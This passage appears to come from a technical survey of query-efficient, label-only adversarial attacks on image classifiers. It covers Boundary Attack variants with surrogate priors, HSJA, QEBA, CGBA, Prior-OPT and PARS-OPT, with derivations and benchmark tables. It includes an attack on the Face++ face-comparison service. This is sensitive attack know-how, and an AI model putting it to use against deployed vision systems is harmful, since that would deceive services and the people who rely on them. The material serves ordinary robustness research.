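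Brunner and colleagues suspect that the adversarially trained ResNet-50 explains why their results in the challenge differed from those in their published ImageNet test. Two rival teams reached similar conclusions. JeromeR found that attacks transferred better from adversarially trained models, and Petuum-CMU found that the best surrogates balance accuracy on ordinary and adversarial images. But both teams attacked defences that mostly used adversarial training, so part of the advantage may come from the similarity between surrogate and target.

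### What the measured cosines predict

The small gain from the ordinary surrogate is puzzling because, by the flat-boundary calculation, its gradient should only need a cosine with the boundary normal well above 0.0019 on a 299×299 image.

Zeng, Gao and colleagues (2023) published the closest measurement to the one needed here in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging Decision Boundary Information*. They compared gradients of Inception-v3 with those of two other networks, first at the original images and then near decision boundaries. To find a boundary point, they moved an image far enough in a random direction to change its label, then moved it back until the correct label returned. From there they followed the gradient to the other network's boundary and took that network's gradient, which should be close to its boundary normal.

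| Where the Inception-v3 gradient comes from | Cosine with Inception-v4 | Cosine with adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| The original image | 0.016 | 0.0021 |
| One boundary point | 0.018 | 0.0026 |
| Average of 20 boundary points | 0.023 | 0.0030 |

At θ = 85°, with w = 0.5 and the step sizes of Brunner and colleagues, practically every candidate would pass if the cosine were 0.016, about one in 220 if it were 0.0030, and only one in 900 if it were 0.0021. In the unbiased walk, one in 600 would pass. The calculation therefore predicts a huge benefit from an ordinary surrogate and almost none from an adversarially trained one, the reverse of what Brunner and colleagues found.

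The measurements don't match the walk exactly. Zeng and colleagues used gradients that lead away from the correct label rather than towards a chosen one, and they started from original images, while a targeted walk starts from a photograph of something else. Their averages also don't show how often the cosine is negative. Still, these differences alone can't explain such a large contradiction. The explanations below are inferences from the flat-boundary model, and the papers do not test them.

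### When the gradient points the wrong way

A surrogate with a negative cosine does much more harm than one with an equally large positive cosine does good. For example, when repeated failures have shrunk both step sizes to the minimum allowed by Brunner and colleagues' rule, one unbiased candidate in 29 passes at 85°. With w = 0.5, a cosine of 0.002 raises this rate to one in 16, and a cosine of −0.002 lowers it to one in 6,400.

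If the surrogate's gradient points the wrong way at the current image, the walk also can't move on until a candidate passes. A failure leaves the image and the gradient unchanged, so the wrong direction keeps contributing half of every proposal's squared length. If the cosine were −0.002 at only one image in a hundred along the walk and 0.002 everywhere else, a success would take 80 queries on average, nearly three times as many as in the unbiased walk. A surrogate can therefore slow the attack down even if its gradient helps at almost every image. The cello example looks like such a case, although one run could also go badly by chance.

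A smaller weight would prevent most of the damage. At w = 0.2, a cosine of −0.002 lets one candidate in 60 pass instead of one in 6,400, while the positive cosine still lets one in 19 pass. If w was near 0.5 in the ImageNet test, it could therefore be a large part of the explanation. A fixed w applies equally where the surrogate is right and where it is wrong. Later attacks vary the weight. *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (2024) gives the surrogate's gradient its own scaling factor in each iteration, and Prior-OPT and PARS-OPT, from *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025), weight several surrogates by their measured quality.

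### A direction that wears out

Even a surrogate gradient with the right sign may help for only a few steps. The flat-boundary calculation covers only the next candidate, and a fixed direction becomes less useful as the walk continues.

The current perturbation is at 85° to the boundary normal, a cosine of 0.087, so it is closer to the normal than a surrogate gradient with a cosine of 0.016. Each accepted step turns the perturbation towards g, which helps at first because the perturbation starts with no component along g. The best combination of two perpendicular directions weights each in proportion to its cosine with the normal, which here means a turn of 10.4° towards g. With δ = 0.05 and w = 0.5, an accepted step turns the perturbation by 2°, so the walk reaches the best combination after about five accepted steps. Beyond that point, the part of the surrogate gradient perpendicular to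 the perturbation has a negative cosine with the normal, although the full gradient's cosine is still positive.

If c is the cosine of g at the outset, the distance can shrink at most by a factor of

1/√(1 + c²/cos²θ)

before the direction is used up. The table gives the greatest possible reduction in distance for a typical ordinary surrogate and for a much better one.

| Angle θ | Current perturbation, relative to the smallest | Reduction with c = 0.016 | Reduction with c = 0.1 |
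|---|---|---|---|
| 89° | 57 times | 26% | 83% |
| 85° | 11.5 times | 1.6% | 34% |
| 60° | 2 times | 0.05% | 1.9% |

A surrogate needs a cosine above 0.0019 to beat chance on the next candidate, but it needs one comparable to cos θ to shorten the perturbation noticeably. At 85°, cos θ is 46 times as large as 0.0019. The benefit also comes mostly at the start of the walk, while θ is still close to 90°. This may be one reason the gradient helped more in the challenge, where the walk stopped after 1,000 queries, than in the ImageNet test, where it ran for 15,000.

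The calculation assumes that the surrogate's gradient is the same at every image. In practice, the gradient changes during the walk, and each change can add a useful direction. The limits in the table are therefore too strict for a whole walk, by an amount that depends on how quickly the gradient changes.

### A fresh direction for every proposal

If a single direction becomes less useful with repeated use, the attack should do better with a different one each time. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) built such a version of the Boundary Attack in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, though their aim was to make proposals that change a network's outputs in as many different ways as possible.

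Output Diversified Sampling (ODS) replaces the Gaussian proposal. For each proposal, it draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for every class, takes the gradient of the weighted sum of the surrogate's class scores, and scales that gradient to length 1. It also picks one of several surrogates at random. ODS does not steer toward the target label or away from the correct one. Because the weights are distributed symmetrically around zero, a direction and its opposite are equally likely.

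Tashiro and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 on 300 ImageNet images with four ordinary surrogates: VGG-19, ResNet-34, DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2. In another test, they used five ResNet-18 networks they had trained on 100 other ImageNet classes. The table gives the median ℓ2 distance.

| Proposals | Targeted, 1,000 queries | Targeted, 5,000 | Targeted, 10,000 | Untargeted, 1,000 | Untargeted, 10,000 |
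|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 73.9 | 41.9 | 27.1 | 45.1 | 4.30 |
| ODS, four ordinary surrogates | 27.2 | 6.8 | 3.8 | 7.6 | 0.57 |
| ODS, surrogates trained on other classes | 41.7 | 13.7 | 8.4 | 11.3 | 0.98 |

In the targeted attack, ODS got as close to the original image in 1,000 queries as the Gaussian walk did in 10,000. If the boundary is flat and the steps are tuned, a tenfold reduction in queries corresponds to a sampling gain of about 3. Ordinary surrogates therefore contain a lot of useful information about another network's boundary.

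Surrogates trained on other classes still reduced the final targeted distance from 27.1 to 8.4. They have no output for the labels in the experiment, so the method of Brunner and colleagues could not compute its usual gradient on them. These surrogates seem to supply directions from a large set to which many networks are sensitive, whatever the label. Tashiro and colleagues found support for this when they measured how much the outputs of a ResNet-50 varied under different proposals. Directions from a VGG-19 spread the outputs about ten times as widely as Gaussian noise did, but directions from networks with random weights did not have this effect.

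ODS avoids both of the problems described above. It draws a new direction for each proposal, so a wrong sign lasts for only one query and no single direction gets used up. These results make it unlikely that Brunner and colleagues gained so little because ordinary surrogates transfer badly. They do not show that the repeated direction was the cause, because Tashiro and colleagues also used several surrogates, one of them closely related to the attacked network, and Foolbox's step-size rules. A direct test would run the method of Brunner and colleagues on the same networks, once with its usual gradient and once with a new direction for every proposal.

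### Curvature along the gradient

The boundary may also curve more sharply in the direction of the surrogate's gradient than in other directions. At w = 0.5, this direction receives half the proposal's squared length, so its curvature has half the weight in the average over proposals.

With a cosine of 0.016 and δ = 0.05, the surrogate provides no benefit if the boundary curves around the misclassified region along g with a radius of about 1.1 times the current distance. That is a tight curve, but the boundary would need it in only one of 268,203 directions. Halving the step size doubles the curvature needed to cancel the benefit, and the walk shortens its steps after failures, so curvature probably causes some of the loss but not all of it. Curvature also causes difficulty for attacks that estimate the boundary normal. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*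 (2026) reports that one of these, TtBA, tests for curvature to escape local optima.

### Why an adversarially trained surrogate may do better

None of this explains why the adversarially trained surrogate helped so much when its gradients have such a small cosine with those of an ordinary network. The most likely reason is that the cosine describes an infinitely short step, while the walk takes long ones. At a distance of 40, a sideways move with δ = 0.05 has length 2, more than three times the median perturbation of 0.57 that Tashiro and colleagues used to change the label of a ResNet-50. If such a small change can cross a boundary, the gradient of an ordinary network may well change direction several times within a single step of the walk.

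Whether a long step succeeds depends on the average slope along its path. Adversarial training optimizes a network to keep its label under small, deliberately chosen changes to the input, which should make its gradient vary less from one point to the next. Such a gradient could follow the broad slope that two networks share and still have a very small cosine similarity with either network's local gradient.

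Other measurements by Zeng and colleagues support the distinction between short and long steps. They moved images along the sign of Inception-v3's gradient until another network changed its label. This took an average change of 39.6 brightness levels per pixel value for Inception-v4 and 54.7 for the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2. If the boundaries were flat, the distance would be inversely proportional to the cosine, so the second network should have required about 7.6 times the change, or more if its boundary is further from the original images, but it required only 1.4 times. The comparison is rough because the cosines are for the gradient itself and the distances are for its sign, but it suggests that the two networks agree much more over longer distances than their local cosines indicate.

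## The same priors in attacks that estimate the boundary's direction

Most queries in the random walk provide little information, because a failed proposal changes nothing unless the attack keeps a record of it, as AHA does. Since about 2019, many label-only attacks have instead estimated the boundary normal by making many small trial changes around one point on the decision boundary and combining the resulting labels. These attacks still draw the trial changes at random, so the same priors help them. They can also test a surrogate's gradient before relying on it, which solves the problem of a gradient with the wrong sign.

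### Averaging many small probes

HopSkipJumpAttack (HSJA), which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright introduced in 2019, repeats four steps:

1. It bisects the line between the current image and the original until it has a point on the boundary.
2. It adds B short random changes, called probes, to that point one at a time and queries each result.
3. It adds up the probes whose result is adversarial and subtracts the others. The total points roughly along the normal.
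4. It moves the image in that direction, deeper into the misclassified region, and returns to step 1.

For example, an image might have three values and a boundary normal of (0.6, 0.8, 0), with one probe along each axis. The first two probes give the adversarial label. The third runs along the boundary, so its label is arbitrary, but in this example it is also adversarial. Adding the three probes gives (1, 1, 1), which has a cosine of 0.81 with the normal. If the first probe had pointed the other way, it would have failed, and subtracting it would have given the same total, so failed probes are as useful as successful ones.

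A real image has far more dimensions than an attack has queries. For B probes at right angles to one another, drawn from a subspace of k dimensions, *QEBA* proves that the expected cosine between the estimate and the normal on a flat boundary is

c · ρ · √(B/k),

where ρ² is again the share of the normal's squared length inside the subspace and c lies between 2/π and 1. In high dimensions c is about 0.80. Since the sampling gain of a subspace is G = ρ√(d/k), the expected cosine equals 0.80 · G · √(B/d). A prior therefore divides the number of probes needed for a given accuracy by G², the same factor by which it divides the queries of a well-tuned walk.

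The flat-boundary model also shows how many queries averaging itself saves (this comparison is not in the papers). If the attack makes the best use of its estimate, each probe shortens the distance by a fraction of about 0.32 · G² · tan²θ / d, compared with 0.083 · G² · tan²θ / d per query for the best-tuned walk. Averaging is therefore nearly four times as efficient before counting bisection queries, and a prior multiplies both methods' progress by the same factor.

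Probes have to be short, because the boundary's curvature can decide the label of a long one. QEBA makes them 1/150,528 of the current distance on a 224 by 224 image. At a distance of 10, a probe changes a typical pixel value by 0.00004 brightness levels. A classifier in a laboratory accepts such fractions, but they are lost to rounding when an online service takes ordinary image files. For these services, QEBA rounds each probe before sending it and averages the changes that remain, which works only with much larger probes. A good prior allows longer probes, since a probe with a G times larger component along the normal can be about G times as long before curvature interferes.

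### QEBA's three subspaces

QEBA keeps HSJA's procedure and changes only where the probes come from. It offers three subspaces, each with 9,408 of the 150,528 dimensions:

- Resized images: the attack draws noise on a grid of 56 by 56 values per colour channel and enlarges it by interpolation.
- Cosine waves: it draws coefficients for the coarsest quarter of the DCT frequencies along each axis.
- Principal components: before the attack, it computes gradients for 280,000 images, averages each over five surrogate models and keeps the 9,408 directions that account for most of the variation.

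The third subspace uses surrogates differently from the biased walk. The attacker prepares it once, and it contains directions to which the surrogates are often sensitive. It does not favour any one of these directions for the image under attack.

The main test used targeted attacks on a ResNet-18 with 50 pairs of ImageNet photographs. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each attack reached an MSE limit.

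| Probes | MSE 0.001, 5,000 queries | 10,000 | 20,000 | MSE 0.0001, 5,000 queries | 10,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All dimensions (HSJA) | 16 | 50 | 84 | 2 | 6 | 28 |
| Resized images | 40 | 74 | 98 | 8 | 32 | 70 |
| Cosine waves | 42 | 76 | 96 | 6 | 30 | 66 |
| Principal components | 36 | 74 | 98 | 4 | 20 | 68 |

With half as many queries as HSJA, the restricted attacks did almost as well at the looser limit and about equally well at the stricter one. With only 50 pairs, the differences between the three subspaces mean little. *QEBA* suggests that 280,000 gradients were too few to find the best components in so large a space. Even so, smooth noise did as well as noise fitted to the gradients of five networks.

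*QEBA*'s own measurement of the normal implies a larger reduction. A subspace with 1/16 of the dimensions reached ρ = 0.5, so it contained a quarter of the normal's squared length. This gives G = 2 and a fourfold reduction in probes. The expected cosine for 100 probes rises from 0.021 to 0.041. *QEBA* gives the second figure as around 0.06, but its formula allows at most 0.052. Part of the difference between the predicted and observed reductions may come from queries that the prior does not reduce, such as those for bisection. ρ may also be lower at other images along the attack's path.

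The starting photograph's fine detail should hinder QEBA less than it hinders the walk of Brunner and colleagues. QEBA's step length in iteration t is the current distance divided by √t. If the steps keep that length and run at right angles to the perturbation, 50 iterations cut the fine detail's share of the perturbation to about a seventh. The walk would need more than 1,500 accepted steps for the same reduction.

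QEBA also attacked Face++, a face-comparison service, to make it identify a woman and a man in two photographs as the same person. After more than 6,000 queries, HSJA's image still showed two pairs of eyes. QEBA's images had smaller and smoother perturbations.

### Smooth probes and a semicircular search

After estimating the normal, an attack must choose the next image. On a flat boundary, the nearest adversarial point is the foot of the perpendicular from the original image. By Thales' theorem, this point lies on the semicircle whose diameter runs from the original to the current boundary point. CGBA (2023) searches along that semicircle, in the plane that contains the estimated normal. Every other point on the semicircle is closer to the original than the current image, so the search cannot increase the distance even if the estimate is poor.

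*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that turns away from the current direction by 45°, then 67.5°, then 78.75°, until the correct label returns. It then finds the boundary by bisecting the arc between the last misclassified point and the first correctly classified one. A turn of 45° reduces the distance to the original image to 71% of its starting value, and a turn of 67.5° reduces it to 38%. CGBA-H, a variant for targeted attacks, starts with a large turn and halves it until the image has the target label, because the region with that label is often narrow. It then bisects the straight line to the original.

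CGBA draws its probes from low-frequency cosine waves; Khine and colleagues run it with a frequency ratio of 1/4. SurFree (2021) doesn't estimate the boundary's normal. It tries individual directions, uses the geometry of a flat boundary to decide where to query, and draws from a DCT subspace, according to *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*. In their comparison, Xu and colleagues list SurFree as running without dimension reduction. Its weak results there, including the largest mean distance of any targeted attack on Inception-v4 after 20,000 queries, may therefore be a poor guide to how it performs with smooth directions.

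*GSBA^K* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2025) keeps the semicircle and the cosine waves but lets the attacker see the classifier's probabilities. It tries to replace all of the top K labels, not only the first, and weights each probe by how much it changes the relevant probabilities instead of counting it as plus or minus one.

A frequency prior is still useful when each query returns probabilities. At a boundary point, exact slopes raise the expected cosine only from 0.80 · ρ√(B/k) to ρ√(B/k), the same improvement as using 1.57 times as many probes. A subspace with a gain of 2 is equivalent to using four times as many. The probabilities help more away from the boundary, where every probe returns the same label. Reza and colleagues use them there to estimate a gradient at the original image and follow it to a better starting point.

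### Searching in an autoencoder's latent space

An attacker can also learn a subspace from images instead of choosing one by frequency. An autoencoder has two networks, an encoder that compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers (the latent vector) and a decoder that turns the vector back into an image. Khine and colleagues' attack, Latent Geometric Chords (LGC), runs CGBA's probes and semicircular search in the space of latent vectors.

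Decoding loses detail, so a decoded image would differ from the original image even without an attack. LGC therefore decodes both the original's latent vector and the altered one, and adds only the difference between the two decoded images to the original image.

Khine and colleagues argue that this doubles the dimensions available to the attack, because the differences between any two decoded images can fill a space of up to twice the latent dimension. But in an attack on one photograph, one of the two images is always the same, and subtracting a fixed image shifts the set of decoded images without adding dimensions.

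They tested LGC on 200 images or pairs per network. The table gives mean ℓ2 distances on ImageNet.

| Attack | ResNet-50, untargeted, 1,000 queries | ResNet-50, untargeted, 10,000 | ViT, untargeted, 1,000 | ViT, untargeted, 10,000 | ResNet-50, targeted, 10,000 | ViT, targeted, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSJA | 29.0 | 4.7 | 28.6 | 4.6 | 21.6 | 10.7 |
| CGBA | 23.0 | 9.5 | 13.2 | 1.7 | 77.9 | 13.7 |
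| LGC | 7.3 | 2.4 | 11.0 | 3.1 | 12.8 | 6.3 |

In the untargeted attack on the vision transformer (ViT), LGC led after 1,000 queries, matched CGBA at 2,500 and then fell behind, as expected from a restricted search space. LGC's images still scored higher on two measures of visual similarity, which matters to an attacker who wants to escape notice.

Khine and colleagues stress that LGC reduced the distance in targeted attacks on ResNet-50 to a sixth of CGBA's. This comparison makes LGC look better than it is, because CGBA's distance barely fell in their tests, from 88.5 after 1,000 queries to 77.9 after 10,000. CGBA-H, the variant meant for targeted attacks, reached 50.4, and HSJA, which uses no frequency prior, reached 21.6. LGC's distance was 41% smaller than HSJA's.

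LGC's targeted start may also use information that the other attacks lack. If the decoded starting image does not get the target label, LGC adjusts its latent vector by up to 50 steps of gradient descent on a classification loss. Khine and colleagues do not specify which model the loss comes from. If it comes from a surrogate, LGC is using a surrogate prior, and if it comes from the attacked network, the attack is no longer label-only. The result also depends on the autoencoder, as replacing one based on VGG16 with one based on ResNet-50 increased the mean targeted distance on the transformer from 6.3 to 10.9.

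### Finding a starting direction

Some targeted attacks need a direction that leads from the original image to the target label. GuidedRay, the attack of Yuan and colleagues, uses sign directions, which raise or lower each pixel value, all by the same amount. It gets a direction from a photograph of the target class by raising the values where the photograph is at least as bright as the original and lowering the rest. This keeps only the sign of each difference, so the direction may not lead to the photograph or even to its label. Such directions reached the target label 39% of the time on CIFAR-10, 12% on CIFAR-100 and 10% on ImageNet, which is about 2, 3 and 20 times as often as directions from photographs of other classes.

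Trying many variants of one photograph helps only if the variants differ. Yuan and colleagues made sets of 200 candidate directions for CIFAR-10 images and sorted the sets by how many of the candidates' signs differed from those of the first direction. In the least varied group, 38% of the directions worked, and 73% of the sets contained at least one that did. If the candidates had succeeded independently, practically every set would have contained one. In the most varied group, the individual success rate was almost the same, at 40%, but 98% of the sets contained a working direction.

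GuidedRay therefore rotates, crops or recolours the target photograph, or adds noise to it, converts the result to signs, and checks each direction with one query, placed as far from the original as the altered photograph is. When a query returns the target label, the attack bisects to find the boundary. It then flips the signs in large blocks of pixels, followed by smaller ones, and keeps each flip that brings the boundary closer.

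On ImageNet, GuidedRay succeeded for 25% of the images within 1,000 queries and 40% within 5,000, compared with 18% and 36% for HSJA. With 30 target photographs instead of one, it succeeded for 77% within 5,000 queries. The success criterion allowed every pixel value to change by up to 0.2, or 51 brightness levels out of 255. A sign direction at that limit has an ℓ2 length of up to 78, over six times the limit of Guo and colleagues. GuidedRay is thus a good way to obtain a starting image, but another attack would have to do most of the shrinking of the perturbation.

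### Prior-OPT: measuring a surrogate before using it

Brunner and colleagues mix the surrogate's gradient into each proposal with a fixed weight. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (ICLR 2025) argues that such weights are set by trial and error and ignore how far the surrogate's gradient is from the true one. Its attack, Prior-OPT, uses queries to set the weights.

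Prior-OPT searches over the direction θ from the original image. Let g(θ) be the distance at which the label changes along that direction, which the attack finds by bisection. To learn whether g rises or falls when θ turns slightly, one query is enough: the attack tests the new direction at the old distance. Each iteration then has five steps:

1. On each surrogate, find the surrogate's own boundary along θ and compute the gradient of its margin there, meaning the gap between the correct label's score and the highest other score. This gradient is proportional to the gradient of the surrogate's own g and costs no queries.
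2. Put the surrogate gradients first and a set of random vectors after them. Remove from each vector its overlap with those before it, and scale it to length 1.
3. For each random vector, use one query to find whether g rises or falls, and add up the vectors with the corresponding signs to form a single direction.
4. Measure the slope of g along each surrogate direction and along the combined random direction, by turning θ slightly and bisecting to find the new distance.
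5. Multiply each direction by its slope and add the results. Turn θ against this estimated gradient, choosing the length of the step by further trials.

In a targeted attack, a surrogate may never give the target label along θ, so Prior-OPT first chooses a substitute target for it.

A surrogate gradient gets a slope near zero if it is useless and a negative slope if it points the wrong way, in which case the attack reverses it.

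The paper's theory can be used to estimate how many queries a surrogate replaces. A surrogate gradient that has cosine α with the true one adds α² to the expected squared cosine of the estimate, while each random vector adds about 2/(πd). The surrogate therefore replaces about 1.57 · α² · d random vectors. On a 299 by 299 image, that is 108 vectors at the cosine of 0.016 that Zeng and colleagues measured between two ordinary networks, but only two at the 0.0021 they measured for an adversarially trained network.

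But measuring a slope takes several queries. If it takes ten, the surrogate helps only when the cosine is above about 0.005. The paper's own threshold comes to 0.0015, but that applies to attacks that use the same number of directions, not the same number of queries.

Prior-Sign-OPT, a variant that uses fewer queries, shows why the measured weights matter. It uses one query for each surrogate direction and gives that direction the same weight as a random vector. With 199 random vectors, even a perfect surrogate would yield an estimate with a cosine of only 0.07 to the true direction, because the random vectors outweigh it.

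The table gives mean distances for untargeted attacks with different numbers of surrogates.

| Surrogates | ResNet-101, 2,000 queries | ResNet-101, 10,000 | Swin transformer, 2,000 | Swin transformer, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Sign-OPT) | 21.2 | 4.8 | 53.4 | 9.9 |
| One | 7.1 | 2.2 | 39.4 | 9.6 |
| Two | 6.5 | 2.0 | 18.0 | 4.9 |
| Five | 5.4 | 1.6 | 12.1 | 2.6 |

When the target was a Swin transformer, using only a convolutional network, ResNet-50, as the surrogate had brought almost no benefit after 10,000 queries. Adding ConViT, a transformer, as a second surrogate halved the distance. The attacker evidently needs a surrogate that resembles the target, and measuring a poor surrogate's slope cannot make up for the mismatch.

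Surrogates helped much less in targeted attacks. On Inception-v4, two surrogates reduced the mean distance after 2,000 queries from 65.2 to 42.6, but after 20,000 queries the mean distance was 18.0 for Prior-OPT and 16.3 for Sign-OPT, which uses no surrogate. On ViT, the final distances were 12.7 for Prior-OPT and 8.3 for Sign-OPT. Measured weights should prevent a bad surrogate from misdirecting a step, but measuring it still uses queries, and the search can still settle in a poor direction.

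### PARS-OPT: adding momentum

Xu and colleagues (December 2025) use momentum to address the second problem, letting earlier steps influence the next one. They call the attack without surrogates ARS-OPT and the one with surrogates PARS-OPT. Both keep a current direction and a momentum direction, and estimate the gradient at a point between the two.

PARS-OPT finds and measures the surrogate directions much as Prior-OPT does, but builds two estimates from the slopes. The first is the same as Prior-OPT's and updates the current direction. The second updates the momentum and must equal the true gradient on average. A few hundred random vectors capture only a tiny part of a gradient in 268,203 dimensions, so PARS-OPT multiplies their contribution, by about 2,100 for one surrogate and 199 random vectors. It doesn't need to enlarge the surrogate's contribution, because the attack has measured the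 whole slope along the surrogate direction.

PARS-OPT also uses queries to decide how far the momentum moves. In every iteration, it estimates what share of the gradient's squared length lies along the surrogate directions, and takes a longer step if the share is large. This requires a second round of slope measurements. Xu and colleagues prove that an idealised version shrinks the gap to the best distance in proportion to 1/T² after T iterations, compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. The proof assumes that g is smooth and convex, which nobody has shown for a deep network.

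They also used surrogates trained on ordinary labels to attack CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The table gives results for untargeted attacks after 10,000 queries.

| Attack | Surrogates | Mean ℓ2 distance | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | none | 35.7 | 19% |
| ARS-OPT | none | 24.0 | 31% |
| PARS-OPT | ResNet-50 | 11.6 | 66% |
| PARS-OPT | ConViT | 10.6 | 69% |
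| Prior-OPT | ResNet-50 and ConViT | 10.4 | 73% |
| PARS-OPT | ResNet-50 and ConViT | 8.4 | 79% |

Either surrogate alone more than doubled the success rate of ARS-OPT, although CLIP's training differs greatly from theirs.

Xu and colleagues' experiments also isolate the effect of restricting the random vectors. ARS-OPT-S differs from ARS-OPT only in drawing its random vectors from a subspace of 56 by 56 values per colour channel. In untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, ARS-OPT-S reached a mean distance of 10.4 after 4,000 queries, while ARS-OPT needed about 9,000 to reach the same distance. In targeted attacks, ARS-OPT-S needed about 12,500 queries to reach the mean distance that ARS-OPT reached after 20,000.

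The two priors did not combine well. Adding one surrogate to ARS-OPT-S raised the final targeted distance on Inception-v4 from 7.4 to 7.8, and adding two raised it to 8.3. On the Swin transformer, the distance rose from 3.8 to 4.3 with one surrogate and to 4.8 with two. The restricted vectors already give a good estimate with one query each, so the queries used to measure surrogates may improve the estimate more if used on additional vectors.

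### Where the random walk stands

Recent comparisons leave out the plain Boundary Attack. It is not among the eleven attacks compared with Prior-OPT or the thirteen compared with PARS-OPT, and neither Khine and colleagues nor Yuan and colleagues run it. Xu and colleagues still test AHA and the biased Boundary Attack of Brunner and colleagues. The table gives the mean ℓ2 distances for these two attacks over 1,000 ImageNet images. The biased Boundary Attack used one surrogate, while Prior-OPT and PARS-OPT used two.

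| Attack | Inception-v4, untargeted, 2,000 queries | Inception-v4, untargeted, 10,000 | Inception-v4, targeted, 2,000 | Inception-v4, targeted, 20,000 | Swin, targeted, 2,000 | Swin, targeted, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased Boundary Attack | 28.4 | 14.2 | 56.3 | 22.6 | 35.3 | 16.0 |
| AHA | 42.1 | 8.5 | 54.1 | 8.1 | 36.1 | 13.7 |
| HSJA | 44.5 | 11.7 | 79.0 | 19.5 | 51.0 | 12.8 |
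| QEBA | 16.5 | 3.7 | 58.3 | 9.3 | 43.0 | 8.9 |
| CGBA-H | 15.1 | 4.1 | 56.3 | 11.6 | 37.8 | 10.8 |
| Prior-OPT | 13.4 | 3.1 | 42.6 | 18.0 | 39.6 | 18.3 |
| PARS-OPT | 9.9 | 3.1 | 43.9 | 12.3 | 36.5 | 6.9 |
| ARS-OPT-S | 25.0 | 3.9 | 59.2 | 7.4 | 34.8 | 3.8 |

The biased Boundary Attack starts well but then slows down. After 2,000 queries, it was far ahead of HSJA in all three settings, and in the targeted attack on the Swin transformer it was also ahead of QEBA, CGBA-H and both attacks with measured surrogates. After 10,000 queries, it had the largest mean distance of any untargeted attack on Inception-v4. The order also changed in the test of Prior-OPT on ViT. With ConViT as its surrogate, the biased Boundary Attack had a smaller distance than HSJA after 2,000 queries (16.2 against 19.4) but a larger one after 10,000 (8.6 against 5.6).

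The fixed grid of its Perlin noise, the brief usefulness of its surrogate gradient and its step-size rule could all contribute. Brunner and colleagues designed the attack for small budgets, where it remains competitive.

AHA, which uses smooth noise and past queries, shows that a random walk does not have to stall. In the long targeted attack on Inception-v4, it finished ahead of QEBA, CGBA-H and PARS-OPT, and close to ARS-OPT-S. But on the Swin transformer, it finished behind QEBA, CGBA-H and even HSJA, and Xu and colleagues do not explain why.

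The two papers that report results on Inception-v4 share four authors and give identical figures for the attacks they have in common. Their results therefore amount to one set of measurements, and an independent rerun could still change the order of the attacks.

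## How many queries each prior saves when measured the same way

The savings in the previous chapters come from experiments with different networks, goals and definitions of success, so comparing them cannot show which prior helps most. Brunner and colleagues compared the priors directly by switching Perlin noise, the difference mask and the surrogate gradient on and off in all eight combinations while keeping the rest of the attack the same. Perlin noise saved the most queries, followed by the mask, and the surrogate saved few.

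### The eight-way test

Brunner and colleagues picked 1,000 random images from the ImageNet validation set and gave each a random target label. They attacked Inception-v3, which labels 78% of ImageNet photographs correctly. For each image, all eight variants started from the validation image of the target class that was closest to the original. The surrogate was the ordinary Inception-ResNet-v2 described earlier. Each walk had 15,000 queries to come within an ℓ2 distance of 25.89 of the original, the length of a perturbation that changes every pixel value by 5% of the brightness range.

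The table gives the percentage of images on which each variant had succeeded after a given number of queries. The last column gives the number of queries each variant took to succeed on half of the images.

| Priors | 500 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 10 | 17 | 25 | 33 | – |
| Perlin noise | 3 | 8 | 18 | 31 | 47 | 57 | 10,826 |
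| Mask | 3 | 4 | 13 | 22 | 35 | 44 | – |
| Surrogate | 2 | 6 | 10 | 19 | 29 | 38 | – |
| Perlin noise and mask | 4 | 9 | 25 | 46 | 72 | 80 | 5,485 |
| Perlin noise and surrogate | 5 | 8 | 17 | 32 | 50 | 60 | 10,277 |
| Mask and surrogate | 3 | 6 | 15 | 26 | 38 | 49 | – |
| All three | 4 | 10 | 29 | 48 | 69 | 85 | 5,432 |

These medians count failed runs as slower than any success, unlike those of Guo and colleagues.

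### From success rates to queries

To turn success rates into query savings, one can ask how soon each variant reaches 33%, the rate that the unbiased walk reached after 15,000 queries. The walk with Perlin noise stood at 31% after 5,000 queries and 47% after 10,000. If its success rate rose evenly in between, it reached 33% after

5,000 + 5,000 × (33 − 31)/(47 − 31) = 5,625 queries.

Dividing 15,000 by 5,625 gives a 2.7-fold saving. The other rows of the next table come from the same linear interpolation, so none of these savings was measured directly. To allow for sampling error, the last column shows the range of savings when the 33% mark moves by two standard errors in either direction. With 1,000 images per run, the difference between two independent success rates near 33% has a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points.

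| Priors | Queries to reach 33% | Saving | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perlin noise | 5,600 | 2.7 times | 2.2–3.3 |
| Mask | 9,200 | 1.6 times | 1.3–2.0 |
| Surrogate | 12,200 | 1.2 times | 1.0–1.5 |
| Perlin noise and mask | 3,500 | 4.3 times | 3.8–5.1 |
| Perlin noise and surrogate | 5,300 | 2.8 times | 2.3–3.4 |
| Mask and surrogate | 7,900 | 1.9 times | 1.6–2.4 |
| All three | 3,000 | 5.0 times | 4.2–6.0 |

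Interpolation gives medians of 11,500 queries for Perlin noise and 5,769 for Perlin noise with the mask, within about 6% of the published medians of 10,826 and 5,485. Sampling error is a larger concern than interpolation error.

The saving also depends on the success rate chosen. The next table repeats the calculation for success rates that the unbiased walk reached earlier.

| Success rate | Unbiased queries | Perlin noise | Mask | Surrogate | Perlin noise and mask | All three |
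|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,500 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 17% | 5,000 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 25% | 10,000 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| 33% | 15,000 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 4.3 | 5.0 |

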